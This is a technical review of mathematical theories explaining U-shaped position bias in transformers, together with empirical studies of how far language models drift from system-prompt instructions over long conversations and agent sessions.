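Several theories derive a U-shaped influence profile from the design of the transformer. This profile shows how strongly each input position affects the model's final token, whereas the curve that Liu and colleagues measured in 2023 shows how often a model answers correctly when the answer is at each position. Influence and accuracy can differ because a model can be sensitive to a token and still answer wrongly, or take one decisive fact from a stretch of text that otherwise hardly affects it.

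The theories also disagree about what causes the U-shaped curve. Most derive it from the causal mask and the residual stream, sometimes along with the position encoding. Another attributes it to what training rewards.

### Paths through the layers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, treat attention as a graph, with an arrow from one token to another whenever the second may attend to the first. The strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its steps, as in the over-squashing bound of Barbero and colleagues. In a network with only attention, the step strengths are the attention weights. The strengths of all paths from token *j* to the last token add up to the share of the last token's content that comes from *j*.

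Under a causal mask, these shares collapse onto the first token. Wu and colleagues prove that its share approaches 1 as the number of layers *t* grows, while the share of any later token *j* is at most

$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t}$$

where *C* is a constant and ε is a lower bound on every permitted attention weight. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Each layer adds to this share, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. The proof requires the query and key matrices, and the products of the value matrices, to stay within a fixed size. The result resembles the causal clustering theorem of Karagodin and colleagues, but it tracks where a token's content came from and not where its vector ends up.

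The collapse can be very slow. With ε = 0.0001, the bound for the second token falls by only 1% over 96 layers. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse further but doesn't prevent it. If a mask lets the first *K* tokens attend to one another, those *K* tokens end up with all the influence, and each keeps some of it. Such a mask would suit a system prompt better than the causal mask, because under the causal mask "French" would eventually lose its share to "Always".

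Position encodings work against the collapse by favouring recent tokens. With an ALiBi penalty of slope *m*, the share of a token *x* positions back is of the order of

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the paths through *t* + 1 layers and grows with distance, while the exponential shrinks. Their product peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. In a 96-layer network, that is 146 tokens back for a slope *m* of 1/2 and about 24,000 for a slope of 1/256. Influence rises back to the first token if the context is shorter than this distance, and otherwise peaks between the first token and the last. Neither shape is a U, although the formula leaves out constants that could change the shape.

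Trained models don't collapse onto their first token either. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) and *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) both describe this mismatch as a problem that Wu and colleagues left open, and both solve it by adding the residual stream to the theory.

### Adding the residual stream

Herasimchyk and colleagues represent a layer with a residual stream by the matrix

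$$R = (1-\lambda)\,I + \lambda A$$

Here *A* holds the attention weights, and the identity matrix *I* stands for the old vectors. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the new vector that comes from attention. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives the influence of each input token on each output token, and the last row of the product is the influence profile.

A calculation with three tokens shows how this can produce a U-shaped curve. Suppose that each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and that λ is the same in every layer.

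| Layers | λ | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (no residual stream) | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

With λ = 0.5, three layers produce a clear U-shaped curve. Ten layers give almost all the influence to the first token, while a much smaller λ leaves most of the influence with the last token.

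Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that these tendencies hold more generally. Each additional layer under a causal mask moves influence towards the start. A stronger residual stream, meaning a smaller λ, moves it towards the end, and so does a position encoding that favours recent tokens. The proofs assume that later tokens attend, on balance, to later positions than earlier tokens do. Averaged over many texts, the trained models in the study came very close to meeting this assumption. In the models with RoPE, only about 0.4% of the comparisons violated it, and by tiny amounts.

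These three forces can combine into a U but don't have to. In one counterexample, the last of three tokens gives 98% of its attention to the middle token, which gives 99% of its attention to itself. In a version of the model with continuous depth, the three tokens' final shares are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, the reverse of a U. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method, tracing sensitivity backwards from the output. They give sufficient conditions for a U and stress that neither the causal mask nor the residual stream forces one.

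With a residual stream, collapse depends on the total of λ over all layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that if this total grows without limit as layers are added, the first token ends up with all the influence. If the total stays finite, every token keeps some influence on its own final vector. A constant λ of 0.01 therefore leads to collapse eventually, while λ = 0.5/*t*² at layer *t* doesn't. Both this result and the theorem of Wu and colleagues require the weight matrices to stay within certain bounds.

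In GPT and LLaMA models, where the residual stream can keep growing with depth, λ would shrink roughly like 1/*t*. Its total over infinitely many layers would still be infinite, but it would reach only about 5 after 96 layers and 7.5 after 1,000, so collapse would be extremely slow. The total is finite for any real model because the number of layers is finite, so we can't tell from the theorem whether the model is close to collapse and would have to measure it.

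### The fit to trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the theory on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using three collections of text. They estimated λ for each layer from the sizes of the vectors:

$$\lambda = \frac{\|\text{new}\| + \|\text{attention output}\| - \|\text{old}\|}{2\,\|\text{new}\|}$$

If the old vector has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2 in the same direction, the new length is 12 and λ is 0.17. If the added vector is at right angles to the old one, λ is 0.11.

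They then compared the predicted profile with measured influence, meaning how much the probability of the predicted next token changes when an input token's vector changes slightly. The distance between the two profiles is the average fraction of the context that influence would have to move to turn one into the other. Over the 30 combinations of model and text collection, this distance was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 with λ fixed at 0.5, and 0.09 with the measured values of λ. In the 256-token texts, the error is about 158 positions for the attention-only theory and 23 with the measured values.

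The fit is impressive for such a simple theory, which leaves out feed-forward layers and normalisation. For the models with ALiBi, the researchers removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the mask and the distance penalties. With RoPE, removing the content would also remove the position signal, so they used average contributions measured inside the network instead. The RoPE predictions therefore depend much more on what the networks have learned, so their success is weaker evidence that the architecture alone produces the profile.

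The results were more mixed for longer texts. At 2,048 tokens, the measured values of λ still gave the best fit for every model, with distances of 0.04 to 0.16. But for BLOOM-7B, setting λ to 0.5 worked almost as well (0.15 against 0.14).

Herasimchyk and colleagues also multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted how influence would shift between the first 26 positions and the last 26. The predicted direction was right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The shifts were usually smaller than predicted. In BLOOM-7B, weakening attention lowered the first 26 positions' share of influence by 0.74 percentage points, where the theory predicted 1.21. These results are stronger evidence than the fit, because the researchers made the predictions without using the altered profiles.

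### The profile of an untrained model

Chowdhury calls Herasimchyk and colleagues' claim to have found an architectural cause partly circular, because they measure λ in trained models. Chowdhury instead derives a profile for a network with random weights. Random queries and keys give scores near zero, so each token attends about equally to itself and everything before it. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector with the same statistics.

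Let *x* be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After one layer without a residual stream, the last token is a plain average of all tokens, so the profile is flat. After two layers, it is an average of averages. A token at position *x* contributes to every average from *x* onwards, and an average at position *y* gives each of its tokens a weight proportional to 1/*y*. Adding up these contributions gives ln(1/*x*), which is large for early tokens and zero at the end. For *H* layers, the influence density is

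$$\rho(x) = \frac{\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

A density of 1 means an average share of influence. This profile has primacy but no recency.

The residual stream adds paths that skip some of the layers. Chowdhury's α plays the same role as λ and is the same in every layer. The density becomes

$$\rho(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{H} \binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

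plus a separate share of $(1-\alpha)^H$ for the last token, from the one path that skips attention at every layer. With three layers and α = 0.5, the density is

$$\rho(x) = 0.375 + 0.375\,\ln\tfrac{1}{x} + 0.0625\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{x}\right)^2$$

and the last token's extra share is 0.125.

| Position | Density | Share of one token in a context of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0.01 | 3.43 | 0.34% |
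| *x* = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.07% |
| *x* = 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.04% |
| Last token | Spike | 12.5% |

The density falls until the last token, where it jumps. Dividing the context into tenths hides this. The first tenth has 24% of the influence, a tenth in the middle about 7% and the last tenth 16%, which looks like a U. But moving a fact from the middle to near the end lowers its influence, unless it lands on the last token.

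This can't explain the recency effect that Liu and colleagues measured. In their test the question followed the documents, so the last token never belonged to the document with the answer. Accuracy still rose when that document came last.

Chowdhury also describes the middle of the context as a dead zone of order 1/(*H* − 1)!. That is true of the formula without a residual stream, which gives a density of about $10^{-26}$ at the midpoint of a 24-layer network. With α = 0.5, the full formula gives about 0.0001, which is still far below average, but the paths that skip some layers raise the density by a factor of about $10^{22}$.

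To test the theory, Chowdhury measured influence in a 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, using random weights and an input of 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.99, and removing RoPE hardly changed the measured profile. Untrained GPT-2 models also showed a U-shaped profile. Some of the position bias therefore exists before training.

The trained version of Qwen2-0.5B still showed the U-shaped curve over 200 texts. Training spread the recency spike backwards into a broad slope over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, and raised the ratio of the highest to the lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model also showed sharp peaks at the joins, but the untrained model did not.

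Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't overcome the initial valley, but the evidence comes only from small, fairly old models. In a further experiment, the valley deepened relative to the last token during training, but the experiment covered only 100 steps with one text per step.

### A U-shape without clustering

Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, come closest to deriving an accuracy curve. They use a causal version of the particle models from the clustering theorems. Each of *N* tokens is a point on a circle with angle $\theta_j$, which moves with depth *t* according to

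$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt} = \frac{1}{Z_j}\sum_{k<j} e^{-\kappa (j-k)/N}\; w'(\theta_j-\theta_k), \qquad w(\theta) = e^{\beta\cos\theta}$$

Every earlier token pulls on token *j*, and $Z_j$ makes the position weights add up to 1. κ sets how much more weight recent tokens get, as in ALiBi. With κ = 1, the first token pulls on the last with about 0.37 times the weight of the last token's nearest neighbour. The sum leaves out feed-forward layers and learned matrices.

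A vocabulary of *M* words occupies equally spaced angles on the circle, and each token starts at its word's angle. After the layers have moved the tokens, a decoder reads the last token's angle and returns the nearest word. The retrieval score is the probability that this word is the one that started at a chosen source position, averaged over random prompts. For the proof, Duerinckx and colleagues replace the hard choice of the nearest word with a smooth curve.

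If the starting angles are random and uniform, the score for a source at relative position σ is approximately

$$\frac{1.25}{M}\left(1 + \frac{2\,S_t(\sigma)}{N}\right)$$

The first term is the same for every position, and $S_t$ contains the whole effect of position. They prove that $S_t$ is U-shaped, with a single minimum between the ends, if κ is positive and

$$t\,a_{\max} \le \min\left\{3-\sqrt{3},\; 2\,(1-e^{-\kappa})\right\}$$

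where $a_{\max}$ depends only on β. For β = 1 and κ = 1, this allows depths up to about *t* = 2.2. The table gives $S_t$ for these values and a vocabulary of eight words.

| Depth | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| *t* = 2 | 4.50 | 3.40 | 3.15 | 3.28 |

At *t* = 1 the end has the advantage, and by *t* = 2 the beginning does. This matches the other theories, in which depth strengthens primacy. The recency arm depends on the position encoding. If κ is 0, $S_t$ falls steadily from the beginning to the end, much like Chowdhury's density with its spike removed.

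The U comes from correlations between particular pairs of tokens, not from token clustering. When the tokens start out evenly spread around the circle, the pulls from different directions cancel on average and the overall distribution stays uniform. But each early token still slightly affects the angles of later ones, and an average over all tokens can't show these correlations. If depth increased until the tokens clustered fully, they would gather at the first token, and only primacy would remain.

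The effect is also tiny, because the correlations shrink like 1/*N*. With 1,000 tokens, eight words and *t* = 2, moving the source from σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.6 lowers the score by 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points, from a baseline of about 0.16. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more than 20 percentage points between the first document and the middle. The theorem therefore reproduces the shape of the measured curve but not the size of the drop.

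One reason is that the last token in the model is just another random word, so it gives no cue to retrieve the word at the source position. A trained model receives a question and has heads that can retrieve the answer. The theory also doesn't cover RoPE. Duerinckx and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a deliberate caricature.

### What training rewards

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that the curve is an adaptation to the tasks a model learns. They borrowed two tests from research on human memory and trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In the running-span task, it had to repeat only the last one to seven items.

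Models trained only on free recall remembered the lists almost perfectly and tended to start from the beginning. Models trained only on running span did best on the most recent items. When the two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, their accuracy formed a U across list positions. Llama 3.2 1B remained almost perfect, but it began its answers from both ends of the list. Similar patterns appeared when the models had to complete a sequence, which is closer to ordinary next-token prediction.

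The recency in this experiment is expected, since one of the tasks asks only for recent items. The primacy is more informative, because free recall rewards every position equally. To find its source, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads items one at a time, showed primacy. T5, whose encoder reads the whole list without a causal mask, started its recall from any position about equally often. This suggests reading in order contributes to primacy, although T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its mask.

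Disrupting the attention sinks in the trained models removed the primacy effect and made free recall worse, but didn't affect running span. Sinks seem to do more in these models than absorb unused attention. The disruption may also have damaged other parts of the computation that free recall needs, so the result doesn't prove that sinks alone cause primacy.

Experiments by Wu and colleagues show that the curve also depends on the training data. Their small attention networks received eight labelled items and had to output the label that matched a final query. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position, deeper networks favoured earlier items more, as the theory predicts, but accuracy didn't form a U. A U appeared only when the training data placed the answer at the first or last position, and only in networks with a position encoding. With a causal mask and no position encoding,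 the networks learned to favour the beginning but not the end.

The two accounts fit together fairly well. The causal mask makes a preference for early tokens easy to learn, position encodings make a preference for recent tokens possible, and the training data determine how strong each preference becomes. The architecture alone can't determine the accuracy curve. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (McKinnon, 2025) found no dip in the middle when Gemini 2.5 Flash had to retrieve single facts from long inputs. Further training can also shrink the dip without any change to the architecture, as in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*.

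### Influence and accuracy

Chowdhury doesn't claim that the influence measure tracks retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to future work. There are good reasons to doubt that the link is simple.

One problem lies in how researchers compute influence. Before the softmax, a model gives each possible next token a score. Chowdhury adds up these scores and measures how much the sum changes when an input token changes. Suppose "Paris" and "Lyon" both have a score of 1, and a fact in the middle of the context raises "Paris" by 3 and lowers "Lyon" by 3. The probability of "Paris", compared with "Lyon", rises from 50% to 99.8%, but the sum doesn't change. If the first token instead raises every score by 10, the sum changes a lot, but the probabilities stay the same. The measure used by Herasimchyk and colleagues avoids this problem because it tracks the probability of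 the predicted token.

Even that measure is an average over ordinary text, where the next word usually depends most on the words just before it. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses a similar gradient measure and links it partly to dependencies in the data. Some of the recency in a trained model's profile may therefore reflect where useful information usually is, rather than where the model can find it. A question can direct an attention head to one sentence in the middle, so a sentence that has little influence on average may still decide the answer when someone asks about it.

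Attention weights are also a poor proxy for accuracy. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes small models trained on 96-token contexts and tested on retrieving values from contexts of up to 768 tokens. Compared with the standard design, one with gated attention had weaker sinks, but its accuracy at 768 tokens depended more on position.

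Whether the standard model was more accurate at the beginning or the end of the context also depended on the context's length. At 96 tokens, its accuracy was 10.9 percentage points higher at the beginning than at the end. At 768 tokens, its accuracy was about 21% in the first tenth of the context and 42% in the last. Picking a value from the context at random would have scored 25%, so at 768 tokens the model was retrieving essentially nothing from the beginning.

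Chowdhury's formula can't produce such a reversal. Its density depends only on relative position and the number of layers, so the curve keeps the same shape at any length. For the same reason, it doesn't explain the loss of primacy that Veseli and colleagues found in inputs close to the context limit. A theory of trained attention might explain both, for example through position encodings at distances that were rare in training.

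Accuracy also depends on the task, and one influence profile can't predict opposite accuracy curves for different tasks. According to *The Position Curse* (2026), language models have trouble locating the last few items in a list when the question identifies them by position. Those items are close to the final token and should have plenty of influence, but the model also needs to count. In the sentence-choice task in *MGAL*, most models did best in the middle.

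To test the link directly, researchers could measure influence and accuracy in the same model on the same questions. They could then change the influence profile, for instance by rescaling attention as Herasimchyk and colleagues did, and check whether accuracy changes at the positions that gained or lost influence.

### The share of a system prompt

In all these theories, early tokens, including those of a system prompt, have an advantage over other tokens, but the prompt's total share of influence can still shrink as the context grows. Suppose the French chatbot's system prompt has 50 tokens. In Chowdhury's example with three layers, these tokens have 15% of the influence on the last token in a context of 1,000 tokens, and 2.6% in a context of 10,000. If every token had equal influence, the figures would be 5% and 0.5%.

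The prompt's share therefore falls by a factor of 5.6 instead of 10, because as the conversation grows, the prompt's tokens sit closer to the favoured start of the context, relative to its total length. The primacy that comes from depth partly offsets the dilution that comes from length. The calculation assumes that every token attends equally to all earlier ones, as in an untrained network. In a trained chatbot, heads that attend strongly to the instruction could keep its influence much higher, and heads that attend mostly to recent messages could make it fall faster.

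## How much do models drift from their instructions in long conversations?

Results vary widely among tests published in 2026. One found no measurable drift over ten turns, while another found that models lose most of an assigned personality within 28 turns. The tests use different tasks, conversation designs and scoring methods.

### How researchers measure drift

Li and colleagues test for drift by asking the same probe question at every round. Simply checking whether the French chatbot's reply at turn 20 follows its instruction would be less reliable, because a bad reply may just mean that the user's message made the instruction harder to follow. They finish the whole conversation before inserting the probe at each round, so it can't influence later rounds. Some probes deliberately invite a violation, such as asking a chatbot instructed to be very joyful to describe its most disappointing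 experience.

A program can check some instructions exactly, such as the language of a reply or a required word. To check tone or character, researchers usually rely on another language model as a judge, and judges make mistakes. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested the judge for *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, on answers with known labels. It caught 98.8% of violations but accepted only 88.3% of the answers that followed the instruction, so a model that never broke a rule would score about 88%. These false rejections lower scores at every turn but are unlikely to make a model appear to drift, because the judge receives only one answer and one instruction at a time, however long the conversation is. For *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the same replies with three judges. A model's score varied by about seven points depending on the judge, though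 the ranking of the models hardly changed.

A model that violates an instruction may still have access to it. To test for this, Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, split each conversation into two copies at the point of the test. In one copy the model gets the next task, and in the other it has to restate the rule. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still restate the rule it broke.

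Tests also differ in whether the instruction stays the same. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compares agents in conversations with the same number of turns, where users either kept revising a request or stated the final request at the start and then only confirmed it. The agents scored 0.469 with revisions and 0.734 without, against 0.778 when the whole request came in a single turn. Most of the loss therefore came from the revisions, and the extra turns can account for only about 0.04.

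### Two chatbots talking to each other

In the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user, and the other was the agent under test. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts covering multiple-choice answers, characters, answer formats, facts to remember and languages. The agent's adherence to its own prompt, averaged over 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, fell gradually.

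The researchers also asked the agent the probe question for the simulated user's system prompt. For example, if the user had been told to be joyful, they asked the agent to describe a disappointing experience, and a program measured how positive its answer was. Over the eight rounds, the agent increasingly followed the user's instruction. It had seen only the messages the user wrote under that instruction, so it may have been imitating them. But after removing the user's system prompt, the researchers concluded that the prompt hadn't caused the agent's drift.

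LLaMA2-chat-70B is several generations old, but the experiment is still influential, mainly because Li and colleagues also measured how attention to the system prompt fades and proposed this as the cause of the drift.

### Fifty turns with instructions from real users

Canaverde and colleagues collected 1,446 instructions from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns or being snarky. They generated conversations in which 200 invented people each ask 50 questions about their day. Eleven models answered every question, so each model's own earlier replies stayed in its context. A reply counts as correct only if it follows every instruction in force at that turn. The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

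| Instructions | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three, all from the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The last row overstates drift, because the model has one instruction to follow at turn 1 and three at turn 50. But the timing of the instructions still matters: after the third was added, average accuracy was lower than in conversations that had three instructions from the start.

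In another version, a new instruction replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its level at turn 1, even as late as turn 41, so a long context didn't prevent the models from following an instruction they had just received. The drift seems to depend on what comes between the instruction and the reply. But accuracy fell faster after each new instruction than it had after turn 1, so the earlier conversation had some effect too, perhaps because it was full of replies written under other instructions.

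Some of the measured loss may come from missing instructions rather than drift. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, which may have included the first instruction. One version of the test avoids this problem by adding and replacing instructions at random, so that every active instruction is at most 15 turns old. Average accuracy still fell by 27%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's fell by 9%, although more instructions may have been active at the end than at the beginning.

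### Tests that find little or no decline

Xu and colleagues found no decline in conversations of 4 to 10 turns. They tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,245 tasks with one to three formatting rules that a program can check. The share of tasks solved changed by +0.53 percentage points per additional turn (standard error 0.46), so the true change is probably between −0.4 and +1.4 points. The models followed rules from the opening turn as often as rules from just before the final reply. The number of rules mattered far more. The models solved 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three.

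This result conflicts less with *SEQUOR* than it seems to. At a steady rate, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy loss of 11–12% over 50 turns would be about 0.24 points per turn, too small for Xu and colleagues to detect. The average loss across the 11 models would be about 0.53 points per turn, just outside their margin of error.

The design of the test could also hide drift. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every rule in at least one of eight attempts, which excluded any conversation so long that this model always failed. The tested models also wrote only the final reply. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written the earlier ones, so a tested model's own mistakes couldn't accumulate.

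Zhu and Yuan didn't find a general decline either. On average, seven models completed the task and followed a standing rule in 90.9% of replies at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost ten points, but it gave only about 25 replies at each depth, so the drop amounts to two or three replies. Its average of 62.4% was the lowest of the seven, yet it came first on the formatting tasks of Xu and colleagues, so a model's rank on one of these tests is a poor guide to its rank on another.

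*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models kept to an early instruction through a long, noisy conversation that stayed within the context window. It cautions that results might differ in a conversation whose topic changes a lot.

### A rule that applies to every function

Researchers can also measure drift in coding agents, because one standing rule can apply many times in a session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code a file of project rules. One rule required the comment "@tracked" at the start of every function the agent wrote or changed. A program checked about 16,000 functions from 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In sessions without the rule, the agent never wrote the comment.

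The rule's position in the file made no detectable difference. Compliance was 67.7% with the rule at the top of a 250-line file, 64.0% with it in the middle and 61.8% with it at the bottom. The experiment could have missed differences below about six points, but a mid-file dip like the one Liu and colleagues found in 2023 would have been obvious. Compliance was also similar across files of 25 to 500 lines.

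During a session, the odds that the agent complied by adding the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. If the probability is 75% for the first function, it falls to about 63% after ten more functions and 49% after twenty.

However, the decline varied greatly between tasks. There was no overall downward trend when the agent added a login system, but when it built an analytics dashboard, the odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, but it stayed high throughout in page and layout files. The agent also moved on to different kinds of code during a session, so the average curve reflects changes in the work as well as in the agent's behaviour.

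McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs independent replication. The decline did appear in a second codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why the results differ

One reason is who wrote the earlier replies. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested four older Gemma and Llama models on the last reply of scripted conversations that were 10, 25 and 50 turns long. The earlier replies all followed the instruction in one version, all broke it in another, and came unaltered from existing collections of text in a third.

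All four models complied most often when the earlier replies had complied, and much less often when they hadn't. The gap mattered more in longer conversations. Each version had nearly the same number of tokens (about 4,700 to 4,900 for 50 turns of questions and answers), so length can't explain the gap.

When a model writes its own replies, one violation can make the next more likely. If a chatbot told to answer in French slips into English once, that English reply stays in its context from then on. A test with prewritten replies would hide this effect if those replies obey the rule and exaggerate it if they ignore the rule.

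Turns are also a poor measure of length. Fifty turns came to about 4,700 tokens with questions and answers but 2,800 with everyday dialogue, and a user can paste a longer document into a single message. Dilution depends on the number of tokens, while the number of replies affects how many chances a model has to make a mistake and then copy it. Three of the four models did better with the dialogue, which was shorter but also differed in content.

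The number of instructions affects the results partly through the scoring. Suppose a model follows each instruction with a probability of 0.95 at the start of a conversation and 0.85 at the end, independently of the others. With one instruction, accuracy falls by 10 points. With three, the probability of following all of them falls from 0.857 to 0.614, or about 24 points. The larger losses with three instructions in *SEQUOR* therefore don't necessarily mean that models drift faster from each instruction.

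Conflicting instructions may make drift worse, as the results for agents with changing requests suggest, but they don't always. McMillan used a second file to forbid comments inside functions, which contradicted the "@tracked" rule. Compliance was 64.1% with this conflict and 63.7% without it.

Drift also depends on the model. The average in *SEQUOR* includes small models such as Gemma 3 4B, and with one instruction the best model lost less than half as much as the average. Newer models still do poorly on some tasks, and their largest losses come when they have to play a character.

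### The size and shape of drift in recent models

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about a day at school. After every four messages, four language models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In conversations without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 after turn 4 to 7.6 after turn 28.

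The rating fell by about 8 points between turns 4 and 8, and then by about 2.4 points every four turns. It was still falling at turn 28, although Leins and colleagues cite other research in which drift levels off.

These figures may overstate how far the models departed from their instructions. The prompt required behaviour consistent with the symptoms, but not symptoms in every message. A real student might also show fewer symptoms once a conversation had settled on a topic, and the study did not compare the models with people.

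*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found drift in conversations of 100 turns. Chatbots told to be sarcastic became less hostile, and those told to be cold became warmer. Both moved towards the underlying model's default style. This suggests that characters drift towards that default, and that a character already close to it may hardly drift at all.

A good recent model seems to lose little adherence to a single clear rule over the first ten turns, and around 11–12% over 50. That estimate comes mainly from one model in one benchmark. A character far from the model's default can fade much faster. No single curve fits all these cases, since some declines are steepest at the start and others depend on the task. However, a newly stated instruction works well even late in a conversation.

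None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra retrieves information perfectly from inputs of up to half a million tokens. That doesn't show it would keep following a system prompt for that long, because the models that Zhu and Yuan tested could still restate most of the rules they broke.

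## Does fading attention to the prompt cause the drift?

In several small or older models, extra attention to the system prompt makes the model follow it more often. This suggests that weak attention to the prompt contributes to instruction drift. But no experiment has shown that models stop following their prompt because attention to it fades as the conversation grows.

The idea also seems to conflict with the theories of position bias, in which the earliest tokens have an advantage. The system prompt comes first, so it should be the last part of a conversation to lose its influence.

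But even a favoured prompt can lose influence as the context grows, as the earlier calculation for a 50-token prompt showed. If Chowdhury's three-layer network has no residual stream, primacy is stronger, but the prompt still loses most of its share. The first fraction *s* of the context has a total share of influence of

$$s\left(1+\ln\tfrac{1}{s}+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

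The table applies this to a system prompt of 100 tokens.

| Tokens in the context | Prompt's share of influence | Share if all tokens counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 16.2% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 0.1% |

The prompt's advantage over an average stretch of text grows from 6-fold to 32-fold, while its share falls from more than half to about 3%. These figures are only illustrative because they again assume the even attention of an untrained network. They also depend on depth, and with six layers the share at 100,000 tokens would be 31%.

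### Attention during a chat

Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 that fading attention causes drift. They tracked the total attention to the system prompt in 12 conversations that LLaMA2-7B generated. Their published curves come from a single head, the 11th in the 24th layer. The total stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one.

Simple dilution would produce a different pattern. If the head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get half the weight at 200 tokens and a quarter at 400, no matter who wrote the text, and its share would fall smoothly during a reply. So this head's attention to the prompt must depend on the user's messages or the change of speaker as well as on length.

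Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory about convex cones. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every positively weighted sum of its members, and attention produces such sums. If the system prompt's vectors lie in a narrow cone with few dimensions, and the value and output matrices never move a vector out of it, the tokens that the model generates stay in or near that cone. This would explain the level stretches. The user's tokens can point in new directions and widen the cone, so the prompt's vectors take up a smaller part of it.

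The theory leaves out feed-forward layers and normalisation, and it doesn't calculate the attention weights. One of its results applies only to very long conversations. For vectors with 8,192 entries, as in LLaMA2-70B, the theory predicts that random user tokens will almost certainly widen the cone to the whole space after about 33,000 tokens, but LLaMA 2 models accept only 4,096 tokens.

Another difficulty is that Li and colleagues measured the drift in a different model, LLaMA2-chat-70B, which is ten times larger than LLaMA2-7B and was trained on human feedback. That training seems to matter, because the chat version of the 7B model gave the system prompt more attention than the original version did, although the attention still fell. They also found that adherence dropped by about 10% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the interface they used doesn't reveal that model's attention weights. They acknowledge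 that their measurements show only that attention and adherence decline together.

### How much of a prompt remains

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) looks for the prompt's trace in the token vectors instead of the attention weights. The title refers to black holes, which keep almost no trace of the matter that formed them.

Xiang runs a model twice, each time with a different prompt followed by the same human-written text. Any difference between the two runs at a token in that text must come from the prompts. Xiang calls this difference in the residual stream the prompt offset. If the model wrote its own continuation in each run, differences between the continuations would also affect the residual stream.

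The offset shrinks roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. When $t$ grows tenfold, the offset falls to a tenth of its size if $\alpha$ is 1, about a quarter if $\alpha$ is 0.6, and a little under half if $\alpha$ is 0.35. The prompt's share of attention also falls to a tenth when attention is spread evenly over all tokens, which matches the case where $\alpha$ is 1.

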